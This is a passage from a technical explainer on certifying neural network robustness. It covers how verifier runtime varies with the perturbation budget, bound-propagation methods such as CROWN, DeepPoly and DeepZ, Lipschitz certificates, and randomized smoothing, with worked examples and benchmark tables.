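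Neither average measures the true growth in runtime, because the first leaves out the hardest queries and the second depends on the time limit. At the largest budget, four of the five runs timed out. If the limit had been an hour and the same four runs had still timed out, the second mean would have been about 2,900 seconds. A curve that levels off near the time limit may therefore reflect the limit rather than the verifier. Both means are less reliable at budgets with more timeouts.

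The second problem is that each input has its own critical radius. Suppose a query takes 1,000 seconds within 0.01 of the critical radius and 1 second everywhere else, and the critical radii of the test images are spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.12. At any budget from 0.03 to 0.11, a fifth of the images take 1,000 seconds, so the mean is about 200 seconds. A plot of mean runtime against budget is therefore flat over this range, even though the runtime for each image has a sharp peak.

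In real networks, too, the critical radius varies widely between images. For one of the 12 MNIST networks, Bosman, Berger and colleagues found a mean critical radius of 0.072 on training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. At ε = 0.04, two of the other networks were robust on 49% and 66% of their correctly classified training images. An average runtime at this budget mixes images on both sides of the peak, in proportions that differ between networks.

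Plotting runtime against ε divided by each image's critical radius would line up the peaks. This requires knowing the radius, which is realistic only for small networks. For larger ones, the largest ε proved robust and the smallest ε with a known counterexample at least show which side of the peak most queries are on.

### Wrong answers close to the critical radius

Computers round when they do arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores in different programs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradict a complete verifier's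 robustness claims.

These errors matter most near the critical radius, where the true margin is close to zero. In the small network, the minimum margin is 0.0012 at 99.9% of the critical radius. If rounding errors or the solver's tolerance exceed the margin, the verifier can report a counterexample that does not exist, as several verifiers did in tests by Troxell and colleagues. A false counterexample also ends the query early, so the measured runtime can fall before the budget reaches the critical radius.

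Errors also occurred at budgets just above the exact critical radius, where Troxell and colleagues found a verifier that reported false proofs. The cause was a programming error, not rounding. A counterexample exists if any other class can overtake the correct one, but one routine returned only the result for the last class it checked. If an earlier class had a counterexample and the last did not, the verifier reported the input as robust. The developers have since corrected the error.

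## Why does one pass of bound propagation take about the same time at any budget?

Bound propagation performs a fixed sequence of calculations in which the budget ε is just one of the numbers. A larger ε changes the results but not the number of steps, because the method doesn't work through a list of cases or run a solver until it converges. Measured times still vary somewhat, because many tools save work on stable neurons, and a larger budget leaves fewer of them.

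### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method gives every neuron its own interval and ignores how the neurons depend on each other. It can store an interval as a centre m and a radius r. At the input, m is the original image and every entry of r is ε. For each layer, with weight matrix W and biases b, the verifier then does the following:

1. Compute the new centre, Wm + b.
2. Compute the new radius, |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
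3. Subtract the radius from the centre to get the lower bounds l, and add it to get the upper bounds u.
4. Apply the ReLU to l and u, and convert the result back to a centre and a radius for the next layer.

Classifying one image takes one matrix-vector product per layer. This procedure takes two, so bounding the network over a whole box takes about as long as classifying two images.

In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, z1 = x1 + x2 + 0.4, z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.8, and the margin is 2.4 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). The earlier interval calculation gave a lower bound of 1.2 − 4ε on the margin, which proves robustness only below ε = 0.3, half the critical radius. The bound is loose because intervals allow z1 and z2 to reach their maximums at the same time, even though z1 is highest when x2 = ε and z2 is highest when x2 = −ε.

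### Backward linear bounds

A linear bound keeps track of the inputs that neurons share. Three well-known methods, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, all compute it by working backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output by a straight line in its pre-activation z. For a lower bound on the margin, use a line below the ReLU where the coefficient is positive and a line above it where the coefficient is negative.
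3. Replace each pre-activation by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left.

The result has the form c + a·x, with a constant c and one coefficient a_i per input coordinate. Its lowest value over the box is

c + a·x0 − ε · (sum of all |a_i|).

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) proves this closed form for CROWN. The budget appears explicitly only in the last term, but it also affects the lines in step 2, because their slopes depend on l and u.

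If a neuron is always on, both of its lines are z, and if it is always off, both are zero. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, with slope u/(u − l). The lower line is λz, and any λ from 0 to 1 is valid. Fast-Lin sets λ to the slope of the upper line, so the lower and upper bounds use the same coefficients. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. It sets λ to 0 when u ≤ |l| and to 1 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the lines. CROWN also lets the two slopes differ, and it handles curved activations such as the sigmoid and tanh. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN's lower bounds on the critical radius are up to 26% better than Fast-Lin's.

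The next table applies the steps to the small network. Both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, so only the upper lines matter.

| ε | Upper line, neuron 1 | Upper line, neuron 2 | Lower bound as a function of the input | Linear bound over the box | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | z1 | z2 | 1.2 − 2x1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.9z1 + 0.09 | z2 | 1.15 − 1.9x1 + 0.1x2 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
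| 0.40 | 0.75z1 + 0.3 | z2 | 1.0 − 1.75x1 + 0.25x2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.7z1 + 0.42 | 0.9z2 + 0.18 | 0.8 − 1.6x1 + 0.2x2 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Every row takes the same steps. A stable neuron's line has slope 1 and intercept 0, and the program can multiply by these values just as it multiplies by 0.7 and 0.42.

The linear bound equals the triangle relaxation's bound here, but in most networks it is looser. The triangle has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and the backward pass keeps only one lower line. Keeping both would give two possible substitutions for every unstable neuron with a positive coefficient. With p such neurons in one expression, the verifier might have to carry up to 2^p lower bounds backwards. Singh and colleagues explain that DeepPoly keeps a single lower line to avoid this growth. If it kept both, its runtime would rise steeply with ε, since a larger budget makes more neurons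 unstable.

### Counting the operations

The lines in step 2 require l and u for every hidden neuron. To get them, the verifier runs the backward pass from each hidden layer in turn, starting with the first.

Suppose the network has n layers, each with N neurons and N inputs. The expressions for all neurons in layer i form an N × N matrix. Carrying them back to the input means multiplying this matrix by the weights of each of the i − 1 earlier layers, at a cost of N³ multiplications per layer. Over the whole network this comes to

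N³ · (0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = N³ · n(n − 1)/2.

CROWN and DeepPoly need twice as many because their lower and upper expressions differ. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) gives the total as O(n²N³), so it grows at most in proportion to n²N³. The table leaves out the ReLU steps, which take much less computation.

| Method | Multiplications | 6 layers of 500 | 12 layers of 500 | 6 layers of 1,000 |
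|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2nN² | 3 million | 6 million | 12 million |
| Fast-Lin | n(n − 1)N³/2 | 1.9 billion | 8.3 billion | 15 billion |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | n(n − 1)N³ | 3.8 billion | 16.5 billion | 30 billion |

None of the formulas contains ε, so the number of multiplications doesn't depend on the budget. Linear bounds need far more multiplications than intervals. In the six-layer example with 500 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin needs about 600 times as many, and CROWN and DeepPoly need about 1,250 times as many.

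Convolutional layers need fewer operations because each neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer. The window widens as the backward pass moves towards the input. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, it covers 3×3 positions after one layer, 5×5 after two and 11×11 after five. These sizes also depend only on the architecture.

A verifier can save time by stopping the backward pass early and substituting the intervals it already has. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) tested DeepPoly with every possible stopping point on 32 networks. Runtime rose with the number of layers in the backward pass. Precision generally kept improving too on networks with ordinary training, but it soon levelled off on networks trained on attacks. For any chosen stopping point, the runtime is again independent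 of ε.

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal result. Abstract interpretation means running a program on sets of values instead of single values, as all the methods in this section do. The paper's tool, Scepter, takes a bound-propagation method and a network architecture and generates a program with a fixed sequence of numerical operations. The weights, the input image and the perturbation radius are inputs to this program. The paper proves that the program computes the same bounds as the original method in exact arithmetic. The proof applies to methods whose control flow does not depend on the computed bounds, and DeepPoly can be written this way.

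### Optimising the slopes

Any λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can search for the values that give the best bound. α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, does this by gradient ascent. It computes the bound and how the bound changes with each λ, moves each λ slightly in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats.

A network with one input shows what this can gain. Let z1 = x and z2 = x + 2, with the original input at 0, and let the margin be 2.2 + 2·ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). For budgets up to 2, neuron 2 is always on and the margin is 0.2 + 2·ReLU(x) − x, which is never below 0.2. With the lower line λx for neuron 1, the bound becomes

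0.2 − ε · |2λ − 1|.

At ε = 1, DeepPoly's two choices, λ = 0 and λ = 1, both give a bound of −0.8, so the proof fails. Starting from λ = 0, the bound rises by 2 per unit of λ, and the ascent moves towards λ = 0.5, where the bound reaches the true minimum of 0.2. Fast-Lin's fixed slope u/(u − l) is also 0.5 here and happens to be optimal. In the two-neuron network, no lower line enters the margin, so adjusting λ would not change the bound.

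Each optimisation step computes the bound once and then its gradient, which takes a small multiple of the same work. If the user sets the number of steps to 20, the optimisation takes 20 times as long as one step, whatever the budget. When it also covers the bounds of hidden neurons, each step includes the backward passes that compute those bounds, so it takes longer, but the time still doesn't depend on ε.

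The runtime is only nearly constant, for two reasons. First, a larger budget makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron has a λ to adjust, although these updates take little time compared with the matrix products. Second, verifiers usually stop as soon as the bound is positive, which may take only a step or two at small budgets, while queries that are never proved use all 20 steps. The average time can therefore rise with ε until most queries use all 20.

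### Measured times

Singh and colleagues timed DeepPoly and an earlier verifier, DeepZ, on the same networks at several budgets. On two MNIST networks with 3,010 hidden neurons, one with sigmoid and one with tanh activations, they report that the timings did not change across budgets from 0.005 to 0.03, so they omitted the plots. DeepPoly took at most 15 seconds on average and DeepZ at most 35.

The times did rise on ReLU networks. The next table shows the average time per image, in seconds, on two large convolutional networks trained to be provably robust using the DiffAI method. The MNIST network has 34,688 hidden neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network has 62,464.

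| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 46 | 331 |

Tripling the budget on MNIST multiplied DeepZ's time by 3.4 and DeepPoly's by about 1.8. These increases are small compared with those for a search. In Jia and Rinard's tests with a satisfiability solver, the same change in budget multiplied the time by about 180 on one small network.

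### Why DeepZ slows down

DeepZ represents the possible values of a layer by a zonotope. Each neuron's formula is a centre plus a sum of noise terms, each a coefficient times a variable that ranges from −1 to 1. Neurons can share these variables, which is how a zonotope records that two neurons depend on the same input.

In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.5, the inputs are x1 = 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5e2, where e1 and e2 are noise variables. The first layer gives

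z1 = 0.4 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 and z2 = 0.8 + 0.5e1 − 0.5e2.

Weighted sums like these are exact. At an unstable ReLU, the output can lie anywhere between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), the same two lines that Fast-Lin uses. DeepZ follows the line halfway between them and adds a new noise variable for the distance to either side. For neuron 1, with bounds −0.6 and 1.4, this gives 0.7z1 + 0.21 + 0.21e3. Neuron 2 becomes 0.9z2 + 0.09 + 0.09e4. The margin is then

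1.1 − 0.8e1 + 0.1e2 − 0.21e3 − 0.09e4.

Setting each variable to −1 or 1, whichever lowers the margin, gives −0.1, the same as the linear bound. Singh and colleagues note that DeepZ and Fast-Lin always have the same precision on ReLU networks without convolutions.

The formulas need four noise variables at ε = 0.5, three at ε = 0.25, and only the two for the inputs at ε = 0.1, where both neurons are stable. Each neuron in a later layer needs a coefficient for every variable created before that layer. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr et al.), which introduced DeepZ, gives this as the reason DeepZ's runtime rises with ε.

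Counting multiplications in a network with 784 inputs and six layers of 500 neurons shows the size of the effect. With k unstable neurons per layer, layer i receives 784 + (i − 1)k noise variables, and each variable requires 500² multiplications. The table omits the first layer, which requires far fewer multiplications because each input has only one variable.

| Unstable neurons per layer | Noise variables reaching the last layer | Multiplications |
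|---|---|---|
| 0 | 784 | 1.0 billion |
| 100 | 1,284 | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 2,034 | 1.9 billion |
| 500 | 3,284 | 2.9 billion |

The work grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons and stops growing once every neuron is unstable. The large MNIST network has more room for this growth because it starts with 784 input variables and can add up to 34,688 more. Its runtime rises from 7 to 17 seconds between ε = 0.2 and 0.3, which suggests that many neurons become unstable in that range, but Singh and colleagues don't report the number of unstable neurons for this network.

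Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so DeepZ adds a noise variable for every neuron whose lower and upper bounds differ, even at a tiny budget. A larger budget therefore adds no more variables, which explains why DeepZ's runtime stays about the same on those networks.

### Why DeepPoly slows down less

Unstable neurons don't add variables in DeepPoly. An expression over one layer's neurons has at most one term per neuron, so the operation count above covers the worst case. Singh and colleagues do not explain why the time still rose from 50 to 88 seconds.

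The most likely reason is that the program skips zeros. According to Müller and colleagues, the CPU version of DeepPoly stores only the terms that appear in an expression. When a neuron is always off, both of its linear bounds are zero, so it drops out of the expression and the program doesn't substitute its incoming weights. As ε grows, some of these neurons become unstable and their terms return to the expression.

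If this were the only cause, the work would be proportional to the share of neurons that are not always off. A 76% rise would then require about 43% of the neurons to be always off at ε = 0.1 and none at ε = 0.3. The relation is less exact in real networks, because an unstable neuron with u ≤ |l| has zero as its lower line and so still drops out wherever the expression uses that line.

Two other observations fit this explanation. The lines for sigmoid and tanh neurons almost never have a slope of exactly zero, so there is little to skip at any budget, and the timings on those networks were flat across budgets. On a smaller convolutional network, DeepPoly was up to twice as fast on the version trained with DiffAI as on versions trained in other ways. All versions require the same number of dense operations, so the difference must come from the values of the weights and bounds. A direct test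 would be to time, at each of the three budgets, a program that also multiplies by the zeros. If the explanation is right, its times should be flat.

### Skipping neurons that are already stable

GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues' version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, makes the runtime depend on ε deliberately. Like progressive tightening, it stops working on a neuron as soon as the neuron is stable. The method works as follows:

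1. Compute intervals for the whole network with one forward pass.
2. At each ReLU layer, select the neurons whose intervals still contain zero, and start the backward pass for these only.
3. During the backward pass, regularly work out the bounds so far, and drop any neuron that they show to be stable.
4. Use the improved bounds to update the intervals of the later layers.

The final bound on the margin is the same as DeepPoly's. In the earlier example of progressive tightening, with the second-layer neuron z3, a backward pass would replace the linear programs and give the same result at each of the three budgets.

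The savings depend heavily on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues tested two ResNet18 networks with 558,000 neurons each. The median time was 397 seconds at ε = 1/500 for the network trained on attacks, and 16.9 milliseconds at ε = 8/255 for the one trained with DiffAI. The second run was more than 23,000 times as fast, at a budget almost 16 times as large. They tested each network at only one budget, so these tests do not show how the time changes with ε on a fixed network.

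On provably trained networks, the times also had a long tail. Intervals settled most neurons for most images, but on the few images where they didn't, the backward passes took orders of magnitude longer than the median. This tail may not show up in the median at all. If 95% of images take 1 millisecond and 5% take 1 second, the median is 1 millisecond and the mean is about 51. If a larger budget raised the slow share from 5% to 20%, the median would stay the same and the mean would roughly quadruple.

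BoxPoly, another variant of DeepPoly, uses a similar shortcut. It keeps the intervals of stable neurons and runs the backward pass only for the rest. Whether a neuron needs the backward pass depends on the computed bounds, so the program that Scepter generates has to check this at run time.

### Current speed and scale

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to bound the critical radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons. Much of the progress since then has come from using hardware better, without changing the bounds. In 2021, GPUPoly was up to 250 times as fast as the original DeepPoly program on normally trained networks, and up to 68,000 times as fast on networks trained with DiffAI. On its largest network, which had 967,000 neurons, GPUPoly took a median of 34.5 milliseconds.

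Neuton, the system used in the tests with different stopping points, translates a short description of a method into a GPU program. On the networks that both tools completed, it was on average 13.3 times as fast as ERAN, the original authors' library, for DeepPoly and 24.7 times as fast for DeepZ. On DeepPoly, it ran at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA, a hand-written library for linear bounds.

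Scepter builds on Neuton and was the fastest tool in the Scepter paper's tests on 44 networks. The next table gives its average speed-up for DeepPoly on networks that both tools completed.

| Compared with | Hardware | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | graphics processor | 5.7 |
| GPUPoly | graphics processor | 6.6 |
| Neuton | graphics processor | 30.7 |
| ERAN | ordinary processor | 87.4 |

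General-purpose programs determine at each step which blocks of coefficients to multiply and how to store the result, often leaving the graphics processor idle while they do so. These choices depend on the network's architecture and are the same for every image and every ε, so Scepter saves time by making them once. For DeepPoly, this cut the idle time to less than a hundredth of Neuton's.

Scepter also completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The other DeepPoly programs all exceeded the 1,000-second limit or the available memory on both networks, and the largest network any of them completed had about 968,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN, which goes beyond a single pass, ran out of memory on ResNet50 and timed out on VGG-16.

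A faster pass also helps verifiers that need many passes. Singh and colleagues tested Scepter and auto_LiRPA separately in the same procedure, which splits the input region of a drone controller into subregions. With Scepter, the procedure processed a median of 6.27 million subregions per second and solved all 80 queries within 19 seconds each. With auto_LiRPA, it solved 12 within 25 seconds. The time per subregion is fixed here, but a larger input region can still require more subregions.

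### Fixed worst-case cost and constant time

For every one-pass method in this section, the architecture alone sets the maximum amount of work. Interval propagation and the dense versions of Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly do this maximum at every budget, so their time should be constant apart from small hardware variations. DeepZ, GPUPoly and the sparse version of DeepPoly do less work when many neurons are stable, so their time can rise with ε until they reach the maximum.

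This makes the worst-case runtime easy to measure. A user can run GPUPoly once on each architecture with a budget so large that nearly every neuron is unstable. The bounds will be useless, but no smaller budget will take much longer on the same machine. Branch and bound has no comparable test, because its runtime usually peaks near the critical radius, which is different for every image and unknown before the search.

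## Can one calculation cover every budget?

Each verifier described so far checks one budget at a time. Some other methods return a safe radius for each input, and no change smaller than that radius can alter the prediction. Checking another ε then only requires comparing it with the radius, so one run over a test set gives the certified fraction at every budget. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "certification" and reserves "verification" for queries that include ε. A verifier can also find a radius by binary search, but it must run a new query at each step.

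A safe radius cannot exceed the critical radius, and the gap between them is the precision lost. The two main ways to calculate a safe radius are Lipschitz certificates, which use an upper bound on how steep the network is, and randomized smoothing, which uses predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

### Lipschitz certificates

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For the margin m and changes measured per coordinate, this means that for any two inputs x and x′

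|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · max |x_i − x′_i|.

Within the box around x0, the margin can therefore fall by at most Lε. It stays positive as long as Lε is less than m(x0), which gives

safe radius = m(x0)/L.

The constant is a property of the network, so it needs to be computed only once. Finding each image's margin then takes one ordinary evaluation of the network.

L has to be the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself. If L only limits how fast each class score changes separately, one score can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε, so the safe radius is m(x0)/(2L). *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) states the result in this form.

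The quickest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. For l-infinity changes, the constant of a weighted-sum layer is the largest sum of absolute weights among its neurons, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, each hidden neuron's absolute weights add up to 2. The absolute weights in the margin, 2.4 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), also add up to 2. The product is 4, and the margin at the centre is 1.2, so this bound certifies a radius of 1.2/4 = 0.3.

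The true constant is only 2. With both neurons on, the margin is 1.2 − 2x1. With one neuron on, it has a coefficient of size 1 on each input, and with both off it is flat. The margin can therefore never change by more than 2ε. The true constant certifies a radius of 1.2/2 = 0.6, which equals the critical radius. The product is twice the true constant because, like the loose interval bound of 1.2 − 4ε, it allows both pre-activations to reach their maximums together.

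In general, an interval pass at a given ε proves at least as much as the product of layer constants. It uses each neuron's own weights instead of the largest sum in the layer, and it can ignore neurons that are off throughout the box. In their survey, Li and colleagues rank general Lipschitz bounds as the loosest deterministic method, with intervals the next loosest and about the same amount of computation per evaluation. The product's overestimate also multiplies with depth, so if each of six layers overestimates by a factor of 2, the certified radius is 64 times too small.

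Even the exact constant can give a small radius, because it limits how fast the margin changes but not in which direction. The one-input network used earlier to explain slope optimisation has the margin 2.2 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 2). This margin is smallest at the original input, x = 0, where it is 0.2, so the input is robust at every budget. But the margin has a slope of −1 just to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so L is 1 and the certified radius is only 0.2.

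### Building networks with small constants

Ordinary training does not control the constant, which *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) describes as typically very large for deep networks. A large margin doesn't make up for this. Brau and colleagues show a standard image classifier whose margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Both distances are in the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

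The usual design limits every layer's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, which gives the whole network the same limit. Training can encourage this with a penalty, but that only brings the weights close to the limit. Training can instead enforce the limit with a formula that turns any parameters into permitted weights, or with an optimiser that moves only among permitted weights. The network must also learn large margins, so training typically penalises any image whose margin is below the level needed for a chosen ε.

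For l-infinity changes, this design fails if the layers are ordinary weighted sums. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that such networks cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d) on some very simple tasks with d inputs. A short argument shows this for logical OR, where the all-zero input belongs to class "no" and every input with a single 1 belongs to class "yes":

1. Each first-layer neuron has absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Switching one input from 0 to 1 therefore changes its pre-activation by at most 1/d on average over the d inputs.
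2. Activations with a constant of 1 cannot enlarge these changes, and neither can later layers whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. Each class score also changes by at most 1/d on average.
3. The difference between the two scores changes by at most 2/d on average, so for at least one input the change is no larger than that.
4. The difference has to switch sign for this input. The margins before and after the switch therefore add up to at most 2/d, and one of them is at most 1/d. Dividing by 2L, with L = 1, gives 1/(2d).

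With 784 inputs, the limit is about 0.0006. A classifier that compares distances to the nearest examples also has a constant of 1 but reaches a radius of 0.5 on the same data.

One solution is to use l-infinity-distance neurons, which output the largest of the values |x_i − w_i|, plus a bias. If no input changes by more than ε, none of these values does either, so the neuron's Lipschitz constant is 1 however many inputs it has. The neuron can also compute the maximum of its inputs, which logical OR requires. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues generalise this design in SortNet, which sorts the values and takes a weighted sum, with most of the weight on the largest ones.

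SortNet certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 8 seconds, or 0.8 milliseconds per image. Interval-based methods took 3 to 7 seconds, and a method based on mixed-integer programs took about 100,000 seconds. SortNet's advantage over interval-based methods is that one calculation covers every budget, since it is no faster at a single budget.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares SortNet with current ReLU networks. The paper's method, AD-CERT, trains a network to match a robust teacher on attacked images while tightening the network's interval bounds. AD-CERT has the highest certified fraction among the ReLU networks at all five settings. An image counts as certified in the table only if the network also classifies it correctly.

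| Dataset | ε | SortNet, certified | AD-CERT, certified | SortNet, unperturbed accuracy | AD-CERT, unperturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.14% | 98.53% | 99.01% | 99.25% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.98% | 98.46% | 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 56.94% | 65.08% | 67.72% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.84% | 54.84% | 53.69% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 18.18% | 28.19% | 25.69% | 40.06% |

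The specialised architecture is still ahead at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art". At the smaller budgets on colour images, the specialised architecture is 8 to 10 points behind. The limit on the Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, so it probably lowers accuracy more than small budgets require. The SortNet results also date from 2022, and training methods for ReLU networks have improved since, which may explain part of the gap.

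The comparison also involves different kinds of verification. Melis and colleagues verified the AD-CERT networks with α,β-CROWN, so every ε needs a new run. Two of the SortNet figures, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet, come from a hybrid whose last two layers are ordinary and need an interval pass for each ε. The pure SortNet certifies 56.67% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so using it instead of the hybrid lowers certified accuracy only slightly there.

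If the computed constant L is 10% too low, the certified radius is 11% too large. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to estimate l2 layer constants, approaches the true value from below and so gives an unsound certificate if it stops early. They also describe flaws in one published certifier that let a model pass as robust on 98.42% of MNIST images at an l2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius. To address such flaws, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof. For l-infinity, a layer's constant is a sum of absolute weights, so only rounding remains a concern.

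### Local constants depend on the budget

A network can be steep far from an image and flat close to it. A local Lipschitz constant L(E) bounds the slope only inside a box of half-width E around the image, so it certifies every budget up to the smaller of E and m(x0)/L(E).

Take a network with one input, the original input at 0, and the margin 1 − ReLU(x) − 9·ReLU(x − 0.5). The steepest slope is 10, so the global constant certifies a radius of 0.1. The critical radius is 0.55. For E = 0.5, the second neuron is always off, so the local constant is 1 and certifies a radius of 0.5. For E = 0.51, the box includes a short stretch with slope 10, and the certified radius drops to 0.1.

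Someone using local constants therefore has to choose E, and may have to try several values. Each value requires new pre-activation bounds to show which neurons can switch inside the box. With k unstable neurons, there may be up to 2^k slopes to consider, the same growth that slows branch and bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call computing a local constant intractable for general networks. Some upper bounds take less computation, but they too must be recalculated for each image and each E. The bounds that Tjeng and colleagues computed once for the whole input domain are easy to reuse but much looser.

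### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It defines a new classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input and returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, is most likely to predict. The noise has the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen and colleagues certify an image as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
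2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the class's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the guessed class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the l2 radius is 1.16.

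The formula comes from a worst case. Among all base classifiers that give the class a probability of p at the original input, the one most vulnerable to a particular shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to that shift. For that classifier, a shift of length r lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier.

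The number of samples determines the runtime. On one graphics processor in 2019, certification took 15 seconds per image for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Newer hardware shortens these times, but certifying an image still takes about 100,000 evaluations at any budget.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n noisy copies get the same class, the 99.9% lower bound on that class's probability is only 0.001^(1/n).

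| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Ten times as many evaluations raise the limit from 3.81σ to only 4.35σ.

The guarantee differs from a verifier's in two ways. It is probabilistic: each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certified images could include about ten false ones. It also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier may still have counterexamples very close to the image. For the guarantee to apply, a user must deploy the smoothed classifier and average over noise for every prediction. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving the input close to the edge of the certified region, where the top two classes are almost equally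 likely.

### From an l2 radius to a box

An l2 certificate covers a ball of radius R, while the budget ε defines a box with the same centre. The corners are the box's farthest points from the centre. With d inputs, each corner differs from the centre by ε in every coordinate, so its l2 distance from the centre is ε√d. The certificate therefore covers the whole box only if ε is at most R/√d.

| Input | Number of inputs d | √d | Largest ε covered by an l2 radius of 1 |
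|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron example | 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.018, or 4.6/255 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 0.0026, or 0.66/255 |

Cohen and colleagues report a best certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5. That radius covers an ε of about a third of one brightness step.

The same conversion applies to Lipschitz networks designed for l2. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales these networks to billions of parameters and compares earlier designs on CIFAR-10. One of them, AOL, certifies 49.0% of images at an l2 radius of 108/255, which covers an l-infinity ε of 1.95/255. AD-CERT's ReLU network certifies 65.08% at almost the same ε, partly because AOL was trained to resist l2 changes rather than l-infinity ones.

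The loss can be acceptable when there are few inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.05 and at the larger radius needed to cover ε = 0.05. For one language model, using the larger radius lowered certified accuracy from 76.2% to 69.4% on a dataset where the conversion involved 14 features, and from 81.7% to 65.0% on one where it involved 25.

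### The dimension barrier

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that using another kind of noise can improve little on dividing by √d. For the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, it must be impossible for any classifier to reliably distinguish the noise from the same noise shifted by an allowed change. A shift to a corner of the box has length ε√d, so the noise must be of comparable size in that direction. At least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions need noise this large. Adding up the variance in these directions shows that the variance per pixel must grow in proportion to ε²d.

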